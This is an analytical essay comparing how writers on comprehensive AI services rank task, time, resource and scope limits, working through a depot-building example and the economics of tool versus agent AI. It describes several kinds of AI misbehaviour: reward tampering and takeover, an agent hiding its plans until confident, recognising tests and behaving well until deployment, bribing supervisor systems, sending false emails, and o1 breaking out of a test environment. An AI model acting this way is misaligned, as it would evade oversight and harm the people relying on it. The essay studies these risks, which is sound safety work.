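A firm that combines internal and external limits still has to decide which ones should get most of its money. Writers on AI services disagree about this, and few rank the limits explicitly. Readers have to infer the other rankings from what each writer treats as the main source of safety and which restrictions each is willing to relax.

### Drexler's bounded goals

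Drexler declines to rank his control measures. In section 9.8 he writes that by listing them he does not claim that any one of them, at any strength, is "necessary or sufficient". His examples are attention to a system's information, its task focus and the pressures of optimisation. He would leave the choice to the AI community, which he expects to learn from experience which kinds of system are reliable, fail or produce surprises.

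His arguments still depend on some limits more than others. Section 19 starts from tasks of bounded scope and duration, then adds pressure to save resources as a way to suppress any remaining wasteful activity. This suggests that he puts the bounded goal first and uses resource limits to reinforce it. But section 9.4, read alone, suggests that he puts resources and scope first. There he discusses restrictions on information and resources at a system's boundaries, along with the competitive pressure to deliver on time and within budget. He calls these considerations fundamental because they apply to any hardware, any algorithm and any level of intelligence.

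Drexler's 2019 email to Shah is better evidence of how he ranks the limits. He complained that many people treat flexible optimisation as the problem, when it usually constrains a system strongly. He wrote that flexible computation seems simply useful for bounded tasks, "regardless of planning horizon, scope of considerations, or scope of required knowledge". He was willing to give up all three restrictions as long as the task stayed bounded.

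How far ahead a system plans is different from how far into the future its goals extend, though. An engineer who designs a bridge in a month has to consider a century of traffic, but the job ends when the client accepts the design. In his email, Drexler allows a system to look as far ahead as its job requires, but not to have goals about the distant future. In section 8.4 of his report, he still calls for objectives bounded in time as well as in space and scope, so his "bounded goal" already includes one kind of time limit.

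In his 2023 review he described the safe goals as "time- and resource-bounded", which moves the resource limit into the goal itself, though he may only have been summarizing the same view more loosely. He also noted that developers were making language models smaller and more efficient, as he had expected, but that better models attract more demand. People then run more copies, which together use more resources and have more effect on the world. A price on computation limits what each run uses but does much less to limit how many runs people buy.

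### Shah's time horizon

Shah ranks time first, though not quite explicitly. In his reply to Ngo he wrote that the main point of CAIS is that services "aren't long-term goal-oriented", and he agreed that they would be dangerous if they were. In his summary of Drexler's report, the bounded task matters because a system optimised for it will not run a long-term planning process. The task limit is therefore mainly a way to get a short horizon. He makes an exception for subgoals that help before the bound is reached, which would include the scheduler's false emails.

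Part of his confidence came from how developers were building AI in 2019. He observed that every technique then in use optimised over a bounded period, and that it was unclear how to get very long-term planning out of any of them. He found one exception somewhat plausible, in which powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment might produce an agent that plans far ahead because the environment rewards it. He thought Drexler had not dealt with this case properly.

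Two years later Shah felt more strongly about a related point, that people may not notice when a system is learning. Drexler separates learning from competence, so a finished system need not go on learning. Shah accepted the distinction but argued that a system could learn without attempting a takeover, failing and trying again. It could make a plan, read textbooks on whatever the plan required, and wait until it was confident of success. Developers could have trained such a system with ordinary short-horizon methods, so Shah is not sure that training can produce the limit he considers most important.

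### A bounded task that takes years

For most services Drexler and Shah would give the same advice, because a small task is usually a short one. Their rankings differ when a small task takes a long time. Suppose the factory's owner wants a new depot and asks a service to manage the project, with a budget of two million dollars and a deadline in three years. The task has one definite result, so it is bounded in Drexler's sense. But the service would have a goal three years away, which is what worries Shah.

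| | Score is final within a day | Score is final after years |
|---|---|---|
| One specified result | Schedule tomorrow's deliveries | Build one depot in three years |
| As much as possible | Earn as much as possible by five o'clock | Maximise the firm's profit |

Defenders and critics would both accept the delivery schedule and reject the profit maximiser. The service that earns as much as it can by five o'clock has a short time horizon, but no level of earnings counts as enough. Its deadline makes slow schemes useless, but it could still gain from a quick fraud.

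The depot is the harder case for Drexler because far more detours can save time overall in a three-year project. Suppose the service could spend six months gaining influence over the local planning office and then finish the rest of the work 1.25 times as fast. By the payback rule for detours, this is worthwhile whenever more than 30 months remain, and at the start there are 36. The service would also have to stay switched on for three years, during which the owner might well want to change the plans or cancel the project. The charge for resources and side effects discourages the service from interfering. The argument depends mostly on that charge here, whereas the charge only reinforced it in the one-day schedule.

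Drexler would probably divide the project, as he does with cancer research. One service could compare sites, another could draw the plans, and a third could order materials, while a person decided what came next. Each task would end within weeks, and the two criteria would agree again. The three-year goal would then belong to the person, or to a coordinating service, with the problems that brings.

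If one service has to keep the goal, Shah's ranking seems safer. A one-month horizon removes the reward for most slow detours at once, whereas prices have to be right for every detour the service might think of in three years. The drawback of the short horizon is that somebody must judge each month's work without knowing how the depot will turn out. That may be tolerable on a building site, where people already inspect foundations before the walls go up.

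### Planning agents that nobody can test

The time horizon is also the basis of a proposed law. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Bengio, BoMAI's designer Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those that it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The depot service fits this definition as well as the profit maximiser does, because the definition doesn't exempt modest goals. The proposal therefore ranks the time horizon above the task limit.

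Cohen's reasons come from the worry that BoMAI was meant to address, that a capable reinforcement learner could seize control of its own reward. In the interview he listed the assumptions behind it:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when that is worth the cost.
- It can't rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would bring high reward.
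- Experimenting with that signal is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action open to it would lead to a successful takeover.

Once such an agent controlled its reward, its main remaining incentive would be to prevent interruptions. The chance of an interruption never reaches zero, so the agent would always have a use for more energy. Soares's broom similarly can never be certain that its cauldron is full, so a maximum score doesn't give either agent a reason to stop. If Cohen is right about the incentives, a task limit alone does little to make an agent safe.

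Drexler would object to the third assumption, since he denies that systems trained by reinforcement learning seek reward. Cohen grants that many people would refuse a machine that gave them whatever experiences they asked for, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. But he expects very capable reinforcement learners to be different, because an agent that considers more ways of getting reward will tend to get more of it. The two disagree about what training produces, and neither position follows from the definition of reinforcement learning.

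Cohen also argued that a developer can test whether an agent would escape only by giving it a real opportunity, which it might use to escape, or a fake one, which it might recognise. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. Cohen said that a method of tricking agents could work for years, and be the subject of hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agents able to recognise the trick.

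This is a serious problem for Drexler's plan to choose measures based on experience. People who use delivery schedulers will learn which file permissions fail and which instructions the models misread, but they may learn very little about a system that can detect when people are watching. The plan suits faults that appear in ordinary use, but the most dangerous faults may not appear there.

Bengio and colleagues also treat resources as important, but they mean the resources that developers use to build an agent. The factory's 50-dollar cap would not satisfy them, because it limits what a finished system can spend. *Position* (2025) considers regulation by computing scale insufficient and argues that regulators should look at the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously.

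A limit on autonomous actions lies somewhere between a time limit and a scope limit. For example, the owner could require the depot service to consult a manager after every 20 actions. A deadline gives less protection as systems get faster, but an action limit does not, because a service that works ten times as fast reaches the manager ten times as soon. An action limit gives less protection when a single action can achieve more. For instance, one message could hire an outside AI service to run the whole project.

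Cohen is less worried about systems that only imitate people. As imitation improves, he argues, a system behaves more like a person but does not become much better than a person at reaching any particular goal. A set of imitators that supervised one another would resemble a human organisation. He does not trust reinforcement learners to supervise one another, because the strongest could take over the reward system and give every supervisor the maximum reward for doing nothing.

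Bribing supervisors differs from the collusion Drexler considers fragile, in which many systems have to coordinate a deception. Bribery works only if the supervisors care about future reward. Drexler's critic systems are fixed and each make one decision, so there is little to bribe them with. Anyone who relies on services to check other services therefore needs to limit the checkers' time horizons too.

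Cohen described language models as a hybrid whose strength came from imitating text, with weak reinforcement learning added by developers. He also thought further training could plausibly unlock abilities beyond those of the people the models imitate. By 2025, developers were using multi-step reinforcement learning, which moves language models away from the kind of system he trusts most.

### Whether limited services can compete

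Ngo doubts that strong limits of any kind can last. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. If the owner divided the depot project among a hundred narrow services, each would be fairly harmless, but fitting their work together would be a large job in itself. Three broad services would be much easier to combine, but each could do far more damage.

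Ngo's sharpest criticism is about the task limit. CAIS needs each service to perform a specific task that people understand. He pointed out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would count too, yet the whole brain would be unsafe in all the usual ways. But he expected systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform those whose divisions people can follow, because people are not clever enough to find the best way to divide up thinking. He also expected services with similar abilities to merge, especially once a single system could pick up new tasks without retraining. This suggests that Ngo considers the task limit essential to the scheme and also the limit that sacrifices the most performance.

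Language models have supported much of Ngo's criticism of Drexler. In 2023 Drexler said that they significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a unified agent would be more complex than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more valuable or safer. The evidence favours Ngo on abilities. It leaves the question of goals open, because a firm can give one general model many small, separate tasks.

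Shah expected single trained systems to replace structured sets of services gradually, because a single system needs more data and computation to outperform them on harder tasks. At any given time, services would do the hardest work, while single systems took over what services used to do. He expected this to continue until AI reached about human level or slightly beyond. If he is right, the protection from separate services would last longest on the newest and most difficult tasks, where people have the least experience of what can go wrong.

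Judging by his objection to the plan maker, Dai gives more weight to corrigibility, a system's willingness to be corrected, than to any limit. There is good reason to agree, because people can repair a badly chosen limit if the system accepts correction, but may otherwise be stuck with it. But corrigibility is harder to specify than a deadline or a file permission, as Soares found with the off switch. Firms also can't yet order it from a supplier, though they can set the limits today.

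Dai also questioned the strategy behind the limits. In section 32 Drexler argues that people could use very capable services to prepare strong defences before dangerous agents exist. Dai asked where the time for unopposed preparation would come from. He argued that as soon as services were good enough, somebody could connect them into an agent or hire them to design one. That person would have a strong motive to hurry if they could take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah suspected Drexler would say that such an agent could not do much more than the services around it. Dai replied that ordinary policing and military defence would then be enough, and Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences against agents.

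Dai also worried about the order in which services arrive. A service that solves technical problems can be quite narrow, but one that judges how a new technology will disrupt society probably needs broad reasoning, so it may come later. He concluded that a world of services could be quite unsafe, and he opposed promoting it until people understood the order better. None of the four limits deals with this problem, because a service can finish one bounded task on time, within budget and without touching anything outside its files, and still give its client a dangerous invention.

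### What users will pay to remove

The essayist Gwern made the best-known economic case against limits in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information, and people approve and carry out any action. A map program that suggests a route is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they save people work and will be more intelligent.

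The first part relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. Suppose the scheduler takes nine minutes and the dispatcher checks its file for one minute:

| Time the scheduler takes | Total with the check | Speed gained by dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 54 seconds | 1 minute 54 seconds | 2.1 times |
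| 5.4 seconds | 1 minute 5 seconds | 12 times |

The check never takes longer than a minute, but it becomes a larger obstacle as the AI improves. A delay of that length is a crippling disadvantage in high-frequency trading, one of Gwern's examples, but hardly matters at the factory, because the trucks do not leave until morning. Shah made a similar distinction. He expected AI systems to take over decisions that need a very quick response, and people to keep most strategic ones, where a few minutes of checking does little harm.

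People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first the person chose most of the moves. Later the person mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, mistakes by the human partners, some as small as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. A dispatcher who only approves schedules may lose the skill to spot a bad one.

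Gwern's second argument begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and more. If A is the agent's set of options and B is the smaller set left by a scope limit, then

max U(a) over A ≥ max U(a) over B

This is true, but U is the score. The scheduler that sends false emails scores higher than one without an email account, so it counts as an improvement under the inequality. The rival firm bears most of the harm, so the market may not correct the mistake. Gwern also says the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be useful. A short horizon therefore removes some of an agent's advantage even when its permissions are broad.

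Much of the extra intelligence comes from choices that have little to do with acting in the world. A neural network can select which parts of its input to concentrate on and devote more of a fixed compute budget to the hard parts of a problem. Training methods can select which examples to learn from. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself during development. Drexler likewise argues, in section 7.6, that open-ended learning can produce skills for bounded tasks. But other gains that Gwern lists require wider access, such as searching the internet, using outside software and running experiments.

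Gwern's argument helps to show how much clients would lose by keeping each of the four limits, though Gwern does not compare them. They would probably lose least from a resource limit, because they already want to control their bills and a system can still choose how to use a fixed budget. The exception is work such as software development, where AISI found that larger budgets keep helping. Clients would also lose little from limits on run length, since most want their results soon. They would lose more from a short objective horizon, because the system can't learn from results that arrive later.

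A task limit barely reduces a service's usefulness when the client wants a schedule or a translation, but reduces it a great deal when the client wants money. As Gwern puts it, nobody wants excellent advice about which stock to buy for a few microseconds when they could have a machine that pays out cash. Scope limits often reduce usefulness the most, because blocking a channel blocks its useful actions along with the harmful ones.

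This ranking is nearly the reverse of what the factory needs. In tests of its scheduler, only removing the scope limit clearly brought the fraud back, while the billing cap mostly prevented waste. Clients left to themselves will tend to keep the limits that save them money and loosen the ones that protect other people. They have less reason to loosen some protective limits. For example, the scheduler doesn't need a rival's booking references or the firm's passwords, so withholding them has almost no downside.

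A resource limit can also fail even if nobody removes it. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on an online forum, describes a planning AI whose plans must stay within its controller's resources, such as energy, money and social power. The post notes that these resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. The best plan for the depot could then be to put the planning service in charge of building it. An owner could prevent this by excluding the service from the resources it may plan with, but that exclusion is a scope limit, which a budget does not provide.

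*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with Gwern that companies are making AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But it also claims that engineers could not reliably produce docile tools if they tried, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. This shows a model going outside its expected bounds to get a job done, but it is weaker evidence of an open-ended goal, since fixing the tests helped with the task at hand. A scope limit failed, but the task may well have stayed as small as before.

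### Where the rankings differ

The table gives each writer's view of the four limits. A dash means that the writer's argument implies no clear position.

| Writer | Task | Time | Resources | Scope | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | First, as part of a bounded goal | Part of the same goal, with no limit on foresight | Reinforces the bounded goal | Useful, but broad knowledge is acceptable | Inferred, since he declines to rank |
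| Shah | Helps to keep the horizon short | First | – | Helps people monitor services | Close to stated |
| Ngo | Essential to services, but hard to keep competitive | Doubtful for a service that coordinates others | – | – | Inferred |
| Dai | Below corrigibility | Below corrigibility | Below corrigibility | Below corrigibility | Inferred from a remark about services |
| Gwern | Users want results, not advice | A short horizon reduces the gains from exploration | Compatible with agency inside a budget | Under the most pressure | Inferred |
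| Bengio and colleagues | No exemption for modest goals | First | Control what developers need to build agents | – | Stated as a legal proposal |
| *Position* | – | Judge agents by their autonomous action sequences | Computing scale is insufficient | Part of the same measure | Stated as a legal proposal |

Some of these disagreements are about definitions. Gwern defines tools as systems that can't act, while Drexler's services can act and include self-driving cars. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against a ban on action but much weaker against bounded tasks. Drexler and Shah could also settle part of their difference by deciding whether three years is a "bounded" time or a "long-term" one, since neither gives a number.

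The word "agent" is also hard to define. Dai thought that an AGI agent was a fairly clear idea, something close to a maximiser of expected utility, while "service" covered everything from image classifiers to strategic planners. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function if that definition is taken literally. He thought the useful meaning was a system directed at long-term goals, but he did not know how to make that precise, as a law against long-term planning agents would have to do.

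Other disagreements are about facts, so better definitions would not resolve them. Drexler and Cohen expect different things from reinforcement learning, and experiments on more capable systems could show whose expectations are more accurate. Ngo and Shah disagree about how much performance a firm loses when it divides a coordinator's work into bounded tasks, which firms could measure by running both versions. It is much harder to find out whether experience with today's services will carry over to systems that recognise when they are being tested, because this would require building systems that Cohen does not want anyone to build.
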